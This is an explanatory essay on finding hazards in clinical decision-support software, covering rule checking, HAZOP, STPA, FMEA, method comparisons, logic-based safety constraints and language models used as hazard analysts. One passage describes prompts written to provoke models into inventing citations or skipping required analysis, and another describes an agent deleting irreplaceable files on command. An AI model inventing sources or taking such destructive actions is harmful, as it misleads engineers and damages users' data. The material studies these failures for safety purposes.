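This set passes every check. It has no contradictions, surplus rules or loops. The tool finds no gaps either, because it builds its list of combinations from the facts that the rules use, and none of the rules now mentions cisplatin. The program will recommend gentamicin to the cisplatin patient, and that recommendation will follow validly from the rules.

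A pharmacist who read those three rules would probably object. The careful repair the developers made with the oncologist is harder to fault. It also passes every check and gives the cisplatin patient a kidney-safe antibiotic. But its rules depend on whether today's plan includes cisplatin, so a patient who had the infusion yesterday would get gentamicin, even though the danger continues just after treatment.

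An internal check compares rules with one another or with a written property. It cannot detect a medical fact that is missing from all of them, or an error that is consistent across them.

Developers also cannot solve the problem by proving that the knowledge is complete. A tool can prove technical completeness, meaning that every combination of the listed facts leads to a conclusion. Clinical completeness would require the list to include every fact that matters to any patient, and nobody has a finished list to compare it with. Fox and Thomson conclude that no one can prove, even in principle, that a medical knowledge base is clinically complete or objectively correct. Developers can only try to capture current professional and scientific opinion in it.

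O'Keefe and O'Leary contrast expert systems with compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions. Testers can check a compiler against the published standard for its language, and if it mistranslates valid code, it is wrong. An expert system is also software, but it models human knowledge, and a model is never perfect, however good the engineering. Robertson (1997), in *Guest Editorial*, considers many of the field's methods at least as rigorous as those of conventional software engineering, but observes that people often apply them to subjects they understand imperfectly. He adds that whether a system creates a safety problem depends on its setting. Even the careful rule set could fail on a ward that has run out of the kidney-safe antibiotic.

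To find such errors, someone has to compare the rules with something outside them, such as a doctor's behaviour. In *Using Critiquing for Improving Medical Protocols*, researchers recorded a paediatrician's actions on a set of test cases and compared them with the formal version of the jaundice guideline. Where the two differ, either the guideline or the doctor may be at fault, so this method also requires a medical judgement.

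A proof tool could also have exposed the careless repair if someone had used it to try to prove that no patient on cisplatin receives gentamicin. But a person can write down that property only after thinking of the danger, which is why safety engineers search for hazards separately.

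## How are the hazards of a decision system found?

People who list a system's hazards from memory mostly list the ones they have already met. Safety engineers therefore work through the whole design methodically, asking the same questions about each part.

Two of these methods suit decision systems well. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team asks how each part of a design could depart from what its designers intended. In system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, analysts ask which decisions and commands would be dangerous, even when every part of the system works properly.

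The search also depends on what counts as a hazard. *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions* (Harrison, Maple and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard definition, "potential source of harm". By that definition, gentamicin is a hazard even in the pharmacy cupboard. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions (Dobbe, 2022, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*). By her definition, the hazard is the order on the patient's chart rather than the drug. This is more useful to a designer, because a hospital cannot do without gentamicin but can prevent the two drugs from appearing on the same chart.

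### HAZOP and its software version

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through a drawing of a plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if there were no flow, more flow than intended, or flow at the wrong temperature. Prompts such as "no", "more" and "late" are called guide words.

The same procedure works for a hospital service. Despotou, Ryan and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services*, build their analysis of an emergency department around it. It goes roughly as follows:

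1. The team agrees on a description of the service and on what each step should achieve.
2. It takes one step, such as a prescription order, and attaches a guide word, such as "wrong".
3. It asks whether a wrong prescription order could really occur and what might cause one.
4. It follows the consequences as far as the patient, and judges how likely and how severe the harm would be.
5. If the risk matters, it looks for controls that would prevent the mistake or limit the damage.
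6. It moves to the next guide word, and then to the next step of the service.

Despotou and colleagues give three controls for a prescribing mistake. Clinicians can look up guidance before they prescribe, the computer can raise an alert, and a second clinician can review the order. The mistake becomes a hazard only if all three fail.

Software has no temperature or pressure, so it needs different guide words. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, developed a variant called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Analysts using it follow each flow of information through the design and consider six ways in which it could go wrong:

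- *Omission*: the information never arrives.
- *Commission*: information arrives when the sender should have sent nothing.
- *Early*: it arrives too soon.
- *Late*: it arrives too late.
- *Coarse error*: the value is so wrong that the receiver could detect it.
- *Subtle error*: the value is wrong but plausible.

The safeguards available to developers depend on whether an error is coarse or subtle. A simple range check will stop a coarse error, such as a dose ten times too high, but will let through a subtle one, such as a dose 15 per cent too high.

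The analysts look for the causes of each deviation in the component that sends the information and for its effects in the component that receives it. If the effects spread further, the analysts follow them when they examine the next flow, and so trace the fault through the system. They may discard a deviation if its causes are improbable enough or its effects are harmless, but they have to record why. They choose a way to handle each remaining deviation. If no acceptable way exists, the design has to change.

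Pumfrey's trials showed that working practices mattered more than the choice of guide words, which he had expected to be the hard part. He had planned a customised table of guide words for every project, with a separate entry for each kind of data. In his second trial, on an aircraft system, the team argued over the entries and kept revising them, then had to go back over finished pages. Members also struggled to define "detectable", because an error that was detectable in principle might go undetected in the proposed design.

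The trials also raised doubts about doing the whole analysis as a team. In the first trial, on a naval gun control system, Pumfrey and two engineers worked informally and quickly produced about seventy entries. The larger team on the aircraft system got through seven flows of information in two days. Pumfrey concluded that a full team is worthwhile for the broad outline of a design, but that for the details one or two analysts can do most of the analysis and telephone an expert when they need one.

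Hospitals more often use a third method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Its users list the ways each component or step of a system could fail, then work forward to the consequences. They commonly score each failure for severity, likelihood and the chance of detecting it, and rank the failures by the combined score. The main difference from HAZOP is that an FMEA team has to think of the failures itself, whereas a HAZOP team gets the deviations from guide words.

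### STPA

HAZOP and FMEA both begin with something going wrong in a part of the system. Leveson started from the observation that a system can hurt people even when all its parts are reliable. Dobbe gives an example in which nothing in the car had to break. In 2016, a Tesla with its "Autopilot" on drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver. American accident investigators found that both drivers had made errors, but also that the car's design allowed its driver to stop paying attention for long periods, and that nobody had designed the automation to recognise a truck crossing its path.

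STPA analysts begin with *losses*, which are unacceptable outcomes. For a dose of cisplatin, these include kidney failure and a tumour that grows because the dose was too small. The analysts then describe the *hazards* that could lead to each loss, such as "the patient is due to receive more cisplatin than the kidneys can tolerate".

Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. In the clinic, the program recommends a dose to the clinician, the clinician orders it and a nurse gives it. The laboratory sends blood results back to the program and the clinician. According to Dobbe, every controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it, which here means a model of the patient's current condition. The program's model consists of its stored data and rules, while the clinician's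 has to include the program as well as the patient.

The analysts then look through the instructions for *unsafe control actions*. An instruction can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when the patient needs it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong moment, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon.

For each unsafe control action, the analysts write *causal scenarios*, which explain how a controller could come to take it. A common explanation is that the controller's information about the patient no longer matches the patient's condition. For example, a ward doctor starts gentamicin on Saturday and the patient's kidneys get worse, but the program's latest kidney result is from Thursday, so on Monday it recommends a full dose of cisplatin. The recommendation puts the patient in danger even though the laboratory reported accurately, the rules are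 correct and the arithmetic is right.

The analysts also write *constraints*, deriving some from the hazards and others by rewriting unsafe control actions as rules against them. In this case, a constraint might read: "The program must not recommend a dose of cisplatin if the patient has received a kidney-damaging drug since the last kidney test." The developers still have to express that constraint in a form the program can apply.

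### One dose, analysed twice

The table applies both methods to one step, in which the program recommends today's dose of cisplatin. The entries are illustrations, not clinical guidance.

| Method | Prompt | What could happen | How it could hurt the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | No dose | The kidney result is missing, so the screen stays blank | The clinician calculates the dose by hand and makes a slip |
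| HAZOP | Late | The new dose appears after the pharmacy has prepared the old one | The patient receives the old dose |
| HAZOP | Wrong but plausible | The program uses a weight from before the patient lost 15 kilograms | The dose is too high but looks normal |
| STPA | Not given when needed | The program does not advise a delay after the patient's kidneys get worse | The infusion goes ahead and damages the kidneys |
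| STPA | Given when dangerous | The program recommends a full dose from Thursday's kidney result | The kidneys cannot tolerate the dose |
| STPA | Continued too long | A reduced dose stays in force after the kidneys recover | The tumour gets too little treatment |

A HAZOP team would find the outdated weight sooner than STPA analysts would. The team examines every input to the calculation, so it has to ask what would happen if the patient's weight were slightly wrong. STPA analysts might also find the problem when they ask why the program recommended too much, but they would have to think of the weight themselves.

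Analysts can find a different hazard more readily with STPA. Suppose the clinic's policy is to cut the dose by a quarter for patients with weak kidneys, so the program reduces 100 milligrams to 75. The clinician doesn't realise that the program has already allowed for the patient's kidneys, and takes off another quarter. The patient receives about 56 milligrams, which may be too little to control the tumour. None of the guide words fits the program's recommendation, because it arrived on time and had exactly the value its designers intended. STPA analysts ask what the clinician believes about the program, which leads them fairly directly to the second reduction.

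The contrast is a matter of degree. A HAZOP team that went on to study the clinician's order would apply the guide word "less" and might then discover the double reduction, particularly if a team member prescribed chemotherapy.

### Deciding how much safety work to do

A thorough study takes many hours of expert time, so the short hazard study that Fox and Thomson propose for the start of every project is only a limited HAZOP. From it, the developers assign the program to one of the four risk levels:

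- **Level 1.** The advice itself could cause a significant, avoidable hazard, for example by recommending a drug that this patient should not have.
- **Level 2.** The advice should not cause a hazard, but the program might neglect something that needs attention, such as a separate illness the patient already has.
- **Level 3.** The program should neither create nor miss a hazard, but it might fail to anticipate a problem that is developing, for example by not telling other staff what someone has already done.
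- **Level 4.** Neither use nor misuse of the program has any identifiable consequence for illness or death.

At level 4, ordinary quality control is enough. At the other three levels, Fox and Thomson want a separate programme of safety work alongside it. The developers carry out a comprehensive HAZOP, change the design to deal with each hazard and run tests to show that they have done so. They may also have the program monitor for hazards during use. They set out the hazards, the design choices and the reasons for those choices in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. The cisplatin program clearly belongs at level 1.

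Fox and Thomson offered the scale only as a basis for discussion, and it has some weaknesses. The levels describe how the program could contribute to harm but do not measure how bad the harm would be. If a level 3 program fails to tell a nurse that a colleague has already given the chemotherapy, the patient could die of a double dose, whereas some level 1 mistakes would cause only a rash. The scale also sets no clear difference in effort between levels 1, 2 and 3.

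A more serious problem is that developers use the shortest study to decide whether to do a longer one. For example, a program that only arranges appointments looks like level 4 until someone notices that moving a cisplatin infusion forward by two days could put it in the middle of a course of gentamicin. If the limited HAZOP misses this, the developers will never carry out the comprehensive study that might have found it. A prudent rule would let a project move up the scale whenever anyone reports a new hazard.

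### A doctor and a diagnostic program

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to a system in which software examines a medical image and suggests a diagnosis. The software is a learned model, trained on examples rather than programmed with written rules. An additional module tries to explain each suggestion. They deliberately left out faults in the model and its data, and concentrated on the interaction between the software and the clinician.

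The analysis started from four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment, unreliable diagnoses, and loss of the clinician's trust. It listed five hazards, including relying on the software too much, ignoring it too readily, and receiving unclear or inconsistent explanations. It then mapped the control structure and examined five control actions, such as "clinician verifies the diagnosis". This identified 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could cause them.

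Some of the unsafe actions belong to the software, which may give a misleading diagnosis or an incomplete explanation. Others belong to the clinician, who may accept a diagnosis without checking it or dismiss the software's advice altogether. Hagiwara and colleagues turned the findings into six guidelines for designers:

1. Make explanations clear and clinically relevant.
2. Show whether the software is still working and how confident it is.
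3. Let clinicians ask for further explanation.
4. Encourage them to think critically, so that they neither follow the software blindly nor reject it out of hand.
5. Keep different explanations consistent and point out where they conflict.
6. Avoid overloading the clinician with information.

Each guideline traces to particular unsafe actions, so a designer can find out why it is there. Some of the underlying constraints are less helpful. For example, "Clinician must not rely too heavily" on the system merely restates the hazard as a prohibition, without specifying how much reliance is too much or how to measure it.

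The validation tested only a small part of this. Hagiwara and colleagues tested whether different explanation methods agreed with each other, using 40 images and a model that classifies photographs of skin as showing an ordinary mole or melanoma. They reasoned that disagreement could warn a clinician to look more closely. Two of the methods highlight the areas of the image that influenced the model. The researchers divided the area that both methods highlighted by the area that at least one highlighted, so 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The average was 0.13. Another pair of methods, which explain a diagnosis through medical concepts, agreed better, with an average of 0.70 on a different measure.

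These results don't show that the warning would work. Hagiwara and colleagues treat agreement of 0.4 or less as low. Average agreement was 0.13, with little variation, so a program that applied this limit to the highlighted areas would warn on the great majority of images, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. In the worked example, an imagined clinician takes a second look at an unusual mole because of a score of 0.363. If that score uses the same measure, it is nearly three times the average, so the methods agreed unusually well in this example.

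The study also does not report whether the model was wrong more often when the explanations disagreed. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that several methods could agree while all reflecting the same mistake. No clinicians took part, and the researchers leave user studies for later. The evidence therefore supports using STPA to generate sensible design ideas for this kind of system, but does not yet show that the resulting design makes diagnosis safer.

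### How much do the analyses miss?

Measuring what a hazard analysis misses would require a complete list of the system's hazards, which is what the analysis is meant to produce. Researchers therefore compare one analysis with another, which can reveal hazards that one of them missed but not hazards that both missed.

Pumfrey's trial on the aircraft system allowed such a comparison because engineers had already analysed the system by asking how each of its functions could fail. The SHARD team examined seven flows and found every safety-related failure listed in the corresponding parts of the earlier analysis. It also confirmed a suspected hazard that the earlier analysis had not described. These results favour SHARD, but the seven flows were a tiny part of the system, three were nearly the same, and some team members had helped write the earlier analysis and remembered its conclusions.

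The trial also shows how much the results can depend on who takes part. Pumfrey, who led the team, was its youngest member and an outsider, and a reserved designer had to face a rather forceful user representative. When nobody could answer a question, the team often assumed an answer so that it could carry on, and some of these assumptions later proved inappropriate. A different group could easily have produced a different list from the same drawings. Despotou and colleagues report a similar concern that FMEA results in healthcare vary between teams, although the exercise is still effective at involving staff and identifying potential hazards.

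Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, made a more systematic comparison. They trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, in which analysts start from an accident and work backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. The students worked in three groups of seven on the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Every group used every method once, each time on a different system, and wrote down the safety requirements it found. The averages were as follows:

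| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types found | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA was the most effective of the three methods but took the longest, with statistically significant differences in both effectiveness and time. The STPA groups used almost all of their two-hour sessions and might have found more with longer ones. Per minute of work, STPA yielded only about a tenth more than FMEA.

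Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the percentages in the first column recall, which normally means the share of the true answers that a method finds. Here, the total includes only what the students reported with any of the three methods, so it leaves out any hazard that every group missed. The three percentages also add up to 100, so either no two methods produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the count included duplicates. The figures therefore show how much each method produced, but not how much the methods overlapped.

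The second column is more informative about omissions. On average, the STPA groups missed 30 per cent of the types of requirement, the FMEA groups 40 per cent and the fault tree groups 70 per cent. Even here the comparison may be biased towards STPA, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner based their list of types partly on Leveson's own classification of control problems. They also developed a software tool for STPA, so they had some stake in the method.

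The students were mostly new to safety analysis, and they produced only nine group reports. Experienced engineers might do better with any of the methods, and the ranking could change. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a comparison by Leveson and colleagues on an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which STPA revealed hazards that the industry's usual procedure had omitted, particularly those involving software, human behaviour and operations. That fits the idea behind STPA, but Leveson, who invented the method, was also one of the people judging it.

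These studies give good reason to expect a single analysis to miss some hazards, but little basis for estimating how many. It is therefore sensible to use two methods with different starting points and to keep the list of hazards open to additions. Despotou and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis whenever new information appears, such as a new hazard or a new version of the software. They also suggest drawing on incident reports, which can reveal hazards that the analysts would not have imagined.

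### Language models as analysts

Much of a hazard analysis is tedious. For a system with 20 control actions, somebody has to consider 80 combinations of an action and a type of unsafe behaviour. Researchers have therefore begun to use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, for this work. For example, Qi and colleagues published a case study of STPA with ChatGPT in 2025.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, observe that such a tool needs its own safety analysis, because it can invent a safety standard or write a constraint too vague to test. Their system, Constitutional Meta-STPA, divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The program then creates an empty slot for every combination of a controller, a control action and one of the four types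 of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies, so it cannot skip a combination. Its instructions also include a "constitution", a set of written principles such as not inventing standards.

The slots guarantee complete coverage only of the control structure that the model drew. If the model leaves the ward doctor out of the diagram, the program will create no slots for them, and nobody will ask about gentamicin on a Saturday. The tools that check a set of rules for gaps have the same limitation.

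Tetteh and colleagues had five models list unsafe control actions for emergency braking in cars, an infusion pump and automatic landing for drones. The average number per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. When they reran four of the models with different random settings, the counts were mostly stable. An engineer who repeats the analysis with one model will get a list of similar length and may conclude that it is thorough, even if another model would produce one four times as long. The longer list isn't necessarily better, because it may contain repetitions or actions that aren't dangerous. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

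It is hard to tell whether two analyses agree. An early version of the tool compared entries by their identifiers and reported complete disagreement between models that had only given the same controllers different names. Tetteh and colleagues then matched entries by the words they share. Comparing entries by meaning instead gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most kinds of entry. The same difficulty would affect any study of human teams, since "dose too high" and "excess cisplatin" could count as one hazard or two.

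In one experiment, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests intended to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation or leaving out a type of unsafe action, and scored the responses from 0 to 2. Without any special instructions, the average score was 1.03 and only 10 per cent of the responses were fully safe. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The best instructions, 21 principles written for safety analysis, raised the average to 1.85 and the fully safe share to 80 per cent.

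In another experiment, the tool analysed itself. The researchers checked whether the analysis mentioned the 21 principles and eight more about running the tool safely, such as keeping a record of every question put to the model. A strong pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered 18 of the 21 and all eight. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and its smaller version, covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. A principle counted as covered if certain words appeared in the text, so a longer analysis had more chances to include them. A second check, in which a language model judged the same kind of text, agreed only moderately with the word search.

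In an earlier run, coverage of the eight principles jumped when the model received the full constitution. When Tetteh and colleagues repeated the experiment under more controlled conditions, the effect disappeared, and the weaker pair covered more of the principles with no constitution. This is a good reason to distrust any single run of a language model.

None of these figures is an error rate for hazard analysis. Safety engineers have not independently scored the same analyses, so nobody knows what share of the real hazards the models missed or what share of their findings were false alarms. Tetteh and colleagues accept this and keep a qualified reviewer in the process. The reviewer needs to check the entries marked "not applicable" as well as those that report a hazard. One of the models, DeepSeek-V3, gave eight unfinished answers, which the tool recorded as "not applicable". The tool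 keeps a record of what happened, but an engineer skimming the report could mistake an unfinished answer for a finding of no danger.

A fairer test of both people and models would use systems with recorded accidents. Analysts who had never heard of the accidents would study the original designs, and researchers would count how many of the known causes the analysts found. The accident record would also be incomplete, but it would be independent of the analysis.

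## How does a hazard become a constraint on decisions?

A hazard analysis produces a list of hazards, such as "gentamicin is on the chart on the morning of the cisplatin infusion". A pharmacist can act on that entry, but a program can't until someone rewrites it as a safety constraint, a condition that no decision may violate and that the program can test against its stored facts. Cant and Mahony argue in *Safety Protocols* that safety engineers should centre their discipline on constraints, because the notion of a hazard can mislead them. Constraints are easier to program, but a clinician who wants to make an exception has to know what the constraint protects the patient from, so the hazard should stay on record beside it.

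### Four rules from the cancer protocols

The OaSiS team could have written a separate constraint for every dangerous combination it found in the protocols. Instead it looked for the reasoning that different precautions had in common. Staff give extra fluid before chemotherapy because vomiting dehydrates patients, and they give antibiotics because a weakened bone marrow lets infections in. Both precautions counteract a harmful effect of a treatment the patient needs, so one rule can cover them. Hammond and colleagues describe four such rules in detail:

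1. If a necessary treatment has a hazardous effect, do something that helps to prevent the effect and is compatible with the rest of the plan. The extra fluid is an example.
2. If a mistake in carrying out a necessary treatment can have a hazardous effect, warn the staff. The drug piroxantrone, for instance, needs a slow infusion because of the risk of major seizures.
3. During a necessary treatment that has a hazardous effect, do nothing that makes the effect worse or more likely, if there is an alternative that avoids it. This is the rule against gentamicin with cisplatin.
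4. During a necessary treatment, do nothing that makes it less effective, if the extra action is unnecessary or has an alternative. Aspirin weakens one form of interferon, but indomethacin, another painkiller, does not.

The aspirin rule concerns safety as well as good treatment. The two are hard to separate in oncology because a weakened treatment can leave the patient with a growing tumour.

Hammond and colleagues intended the rules about fluid and infusion rates to produce instructions and warnings, and those about gentamicin and aspirin to check clinicians' changes to a plan. *Safety reasoning in medical decision support* (Hammond, Sergot and Wyatt, 1996) describes how the rules could also help people who write protocols, by generating safety clauses semi-automatically for new clinical trials. The earlier paper had warned that highly trained clinicians might find such text patronising.

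A general rule can replace many specific constraints. Suppose that ten necessary treatments can damage the kidneys and 15 other drugs can make the damage worse. Developers would need 150 constraints to cover every pair, whereas the general rule needs 25 facts about individual drugs, plus a list of alternatives. When another drug that can worsen the damage comes on the market, developers need to add only one fact to cover its use with all ten treatments. The European project listed by CORDIS planned to use these rules, which it called "safety axioms", against unforeseeable hazards. They can catch a combination that nobody foresaw, but only if someone has recorded what each drug does.

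### The gentamicin rule as a constraint

The team wrote OaSiS in Prolog, a programming language based on logic (Hammond, 1994, *OaSiS*). OaSiS applied the gentamicin and aspirin rules as *integrity constraints*. The term comes from databases, where it means a sentence that must remain true whatever anyone enters, such as "no two patients have the same hospital number".

An integrity constraint works differently from the if-then rules in the rest of the knowledge base. Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, illustrates the difference with the British Nationality Act of 1981. One section lets a minister deprive certain people of citizenship only if the minister is satisfied that letting them remain citizens would be bad for the public. Suppose a programmer encodes this as an ordinary rule: if the minister deprives someone of citizenship, then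 the minister is satisfied. Given a deprivation, the program would conclude that the minister was satisfied, and so would never detect a breach of this condition. The same mistake in a clinical program would lead it to infer from the order for gentamicin that the drug is safe for this patient.

Kowalski therefore writes a prohibition as a denial, in the form "not (A and B)". If A and B are both true, the program has found an inconsistency, and something has to give way. A simplified version of the gentamicin rule in this form looks like this, with capital letters marking the variables:

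```
not ( add(Drug, Plan)
      and necessary(Treatment, Plan)
      and produces(Treatment, Effect)
      and hazardous(Effect)
      and aggravates(Drug, Effect)
      and alternative(Drug, Other)
      and not aggravates(Other, Effect) )
```

The knowledge base and today's plan supply five facts. Here `drug_b` stands for an antibiotic that does not harm the kidneys.

```
necessary(cisplatin, today)
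produces(cisplatin, kidney_damage)
hazardous(kidney_damage)
aggravates(gentamicin, kidney_damage)
alternative(gentamicin, drug_b)
```

The clinician asks to add gentamicin to today's plan. Before storing the change, the program tries to satisfy every condition inside the brackets:

| Condition | What the program finds |
|---|---|
| Someone wants to add a drug | Gentamicin, today |
| The plan has a necessary treatment | Cisplatin |
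| The treatment produces an effect | Kidney damage |
| The effect is hazardous | Yes |
| The new drug aggravates the effect | Yes, for gentamicin |
| The new drug has an alternative | Drug B |
| The alternative does not aggravate the effect | Nothing recorded against drug B |

All seven conditions hold, so the change would violate the constraint and the program rejects it. The search also found drug B, which the program can offer instead. If the clinician accepts, the program runs the check again with drug B as the new drug. It finds no record that drug B aggravates kidney damage, so the match fails at the fifth condition and drug B goes on the chart.

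Dropping cisplatin would also have removed the inconsistency. Kowalski points out that a law's wording often indicates which of two conflicting things should be given up. In the Nationality Act, that is the deprivation of citizenship rather than the minister's opinion. Here the rule describes cisplatin as necessary, so the new drug should be dropped.

### Drugs that nobody recorded

If the fact that gentamicin aggravates kidney damage is missing, the fifth condition fails and the program adds gentamicin to the chart without a warning, as it would a harmless drug. Programs of this kind treat anything they cannot find or derive as false, which logicians call the closed-world assumption.

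Even a spelling can cause this failure. Hammond and colleagues write "gentamycin", and a program that compared names letter by letter would find nothing recorded against "gentamicin". Hospitals can deal with that by making staff choose drugs from a coded list. Other omissions are harder to notice:

- Drug B also harms the kidneys, but nobody has recorded it. The seventh condition then holds by default, and the program recommends a dangerous drug as the safe choice.
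- Nobody has recorded an alternative to gentamicin. The sixth condition fails, so the program accepts gentamicin in silence, although it has every fact it needs to recognise the danger.

The condition about alternatives is sensible because a clinician with no other option may have to accept some risk to the kidneys. The clinician should still know about the risk, so the developers can add a second constraint that leaves out the last two conditions and issues a warning instead of a refusal.

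Kowalski suggests letting a program treat a missing fact as false only after someone has declared the relevant definition complete. In the clinic, a pharmacist would mark each drug as reviewed for its effect on the kidneys. If a clinician ordered a drug without that mark, the program would report the effect as unknown and refer the order to a pharmacist.

This remedy would require a hospital with 500 drugs and 20 hazardous effects to make 10,000 separate judgements and revisit them as the evidence changed. Until the pharmacists finished, the program would keep interrupting people about harmless drugs. The team could start with the drugs and effects that its hazard analysis ranked highest, but the program would still treat a missing record as evidence of safety for all the others. A pharmacist might also mark a drug as reviewed after overlooking a crucial report.

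The patient's record can have gaps too. If another hospital gave the cisplatin and nobody entered it, even the most thorough list of drugs won't help. One known fault of drug alerts, according to *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems*, is that they may not match the medicines a patient is actually taking. The paper advises designers to check whether the information their system retrieves is out of date.

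### Before, during and after

Like the rules before the developers repaired them with the oncologist, the constraint above covers only today's plan, not the period immediately after treatment. It also doesn't specify the order in which drugs are given. Hammond and colleagues note that staff always give taxol, another chemotherapy drug, before cisplatin, because the reverse order can cause a severe fall in white blood cells. Both sequences contain the same two drugs, so a constraint that only lists a plan's contents would permit both or forbid both.

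To detect when a drug order overlaps a period of danger from an earlier treatment, developers can give every treatment a start and an end. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient receives cisplatin on day 1 and the extra danger to the kidneys lasts until day 8. A clinician then orders gentamicin for days 6 to 10. Two periods overlap if each starts no later than the other ends. Day 1 comes before day 10 and day 6 before day 8, so the program rejects the order. It would accept a course from day 9 to day 13, which starts after the danger has ended.

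The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to define "immediately after" as a specific length of time, and the right length may depend on the patient's kidney function. Nurses have to record when each infusion actually took place, and the program must repeat the check whenever anyone changes a date. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that their first encoding could not represent the order of events in time, which was one reason they experimented with a richer logic.

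### When every option violates a constraint

Hammond and colleagues limit the gentamicin rule to drugs with an alternative, but this does not quite guarantee that the clinician always has something left to prescribe.

Suppose that drug B spares the kidneys but makes cisplatin less effective. If the clinician requests gentamicin, the program rejects it because drug B is an alternative that does not harm the kidneys. If the clinician then requests drug B, the program rejects it under the aspirin rule, because drug B weakens a necessary treatment and gentamicin is an alternative. Prescribing no antibiotic would leave the patient open to infection, and if the developers have sensibly written a constraint against that too, the program rejects every option.

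Counting a drug as an alternative only if it satisfies all the other constraints does not solve the problem, because gentamicin is then acceptable if drug B is not, and drug B is acceptable if gentamicin is not. Either answer is consistent, and the logic provides no basis for choosing between them.

Developers can rank the constraints in advance, so that protecting the kidneys always takes priority over preserving the effect of cisplatin, or the reverse. This is quick and predictable, but a fixed order will be wrong for some patients, because kidney damage is the main concern for someone with a single kidney and less effective treatment is the main concern for someone with a fast-growing tumour.

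Designers can also give each outcome a numerical value and have the program select the plan with the best total. This handles individual patients better, provided someone can put a number on outcomes such as losing a kidney. It takes more computing time, because the program must find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it has to examine every plan.

The simplest remedy is for the program to stop, show the clinician which constraints conflict, and let the clinician decide. This makes sense for a system that only gives advice, but the patient has no antibiotic while the program waits for an answer.

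### Planning around a constraint

OaSiS used its constraints to filter changes that a clinician had already proposed. A filter can check any proposal, whether a person or a program made it. Developers can also read and test the constraints separately from the rest of the system. In *Integrity Constraints for General-Purpose Knowledge Bases*, Cruz-Filipe, Nunes and Schneider-Kamp regard this as part of the purpose of integrity constraints. However, a filter acts only after a plan has been proposed, so it can reject a bad plan but usually offers little help in finding a good one. The gentamicin rule is unusual because checking it also produces an alternative.

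Kowalski describes how to build constraints into the rules themselves. The developers add the condition "and today's plan does not include cisplatin" to every rule that recommends gentamicin, so the program never proposes the combination. But the prohibition is then scattered across many rules, where a pharmacist will have trouble finding it, and a colleague who later writes a new gentamicin rule may forget the condition. The method also doesn't stop the clinician in the cisplatin case, who enters gentamicin by hand without using the program's rules.

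For facts that people enter, Kowalski has a second method, which keeps the fact but stops other rules from using it. This works for nationality law, where someone who is in the country in breach of the immigration laws does not count as "ordinarily resident". It would be dangerous for prescriptions, because the program would ignore the gentamicin but the nurse would still give it.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, put the constraints into planning, the search for a series of actions that will achieve a goal. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. One of their examples is a software agent that obeys an order to free some disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. They propose two kinds of constraint. If *W*₀ is the state of the world at the start and *W*₁ to *W*ₙ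 are the states after each action, then:

- `dont-disturb(C)` means that if the condition *C* is true in *W*₀, it must also be true in every state from *W*₁ to *W*ₙ. It takes priority over the user's orders.
- `restore(C)` means that if *C* is true in *W*₀, it must be true again in the final state, *W*ₙ, unless the user's goal requires it to be false.

Suppose the agent must not disturb the condition that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. While looking for ways to free space, the planner considers deleting a file called `paper.tex`. It compares the effect of the deletion with the constraint and works out that the two conflict if the paper is not on tape. It then has four possible responses:

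1. *Disavow* the problem, if the effect was already true at the start. The paper still exists, so this fails.
2. *Confront* it, if the action has the bad effect only in certain circumstances, by making sure that those circumstances do not arise. Deletion always removes the file, so this fails too.
3. *Evade* it by adding a step that makes the effect acceptable. The agent can copy the paper to tape first.
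4. *Refuse* the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

The agent refuses the user's request if there is no safe way to carry it out. A plain filter would simply have rejected the deletion, whereas the planner can find the extra step that makes it safe. Giving fluid before chemotherapy is a similar step.

A `restore` constraint would suit a program that pauses a patient's blood pressure tablets for the infusion. The tablets must be back on the chart by the end of the plan, unless the doctor meant to stop them for good.

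The definitions also rule out one kind of deadlock. There is no general procedure for finding out whether a set of ordinary constraints on an agent's behaviour is consistent. A set of `dont-disturb` constraints is always consistent because they forbid only new violations, and an agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing.

That guarantee is less reassuring in a hospital. If gentamicin and cisplatin are both on the chart when the program starts, the guarantee doesn't require it to remove either of them. Doing nothing for a patient with a low white cell count may be the most dangerous choice. Weld and Etzioni considered the second half of Asimov's law, which they called "vigilance", but expected users to find a vigilant agent extremely annoying. They also feared that it might spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent instead of doing useful work.

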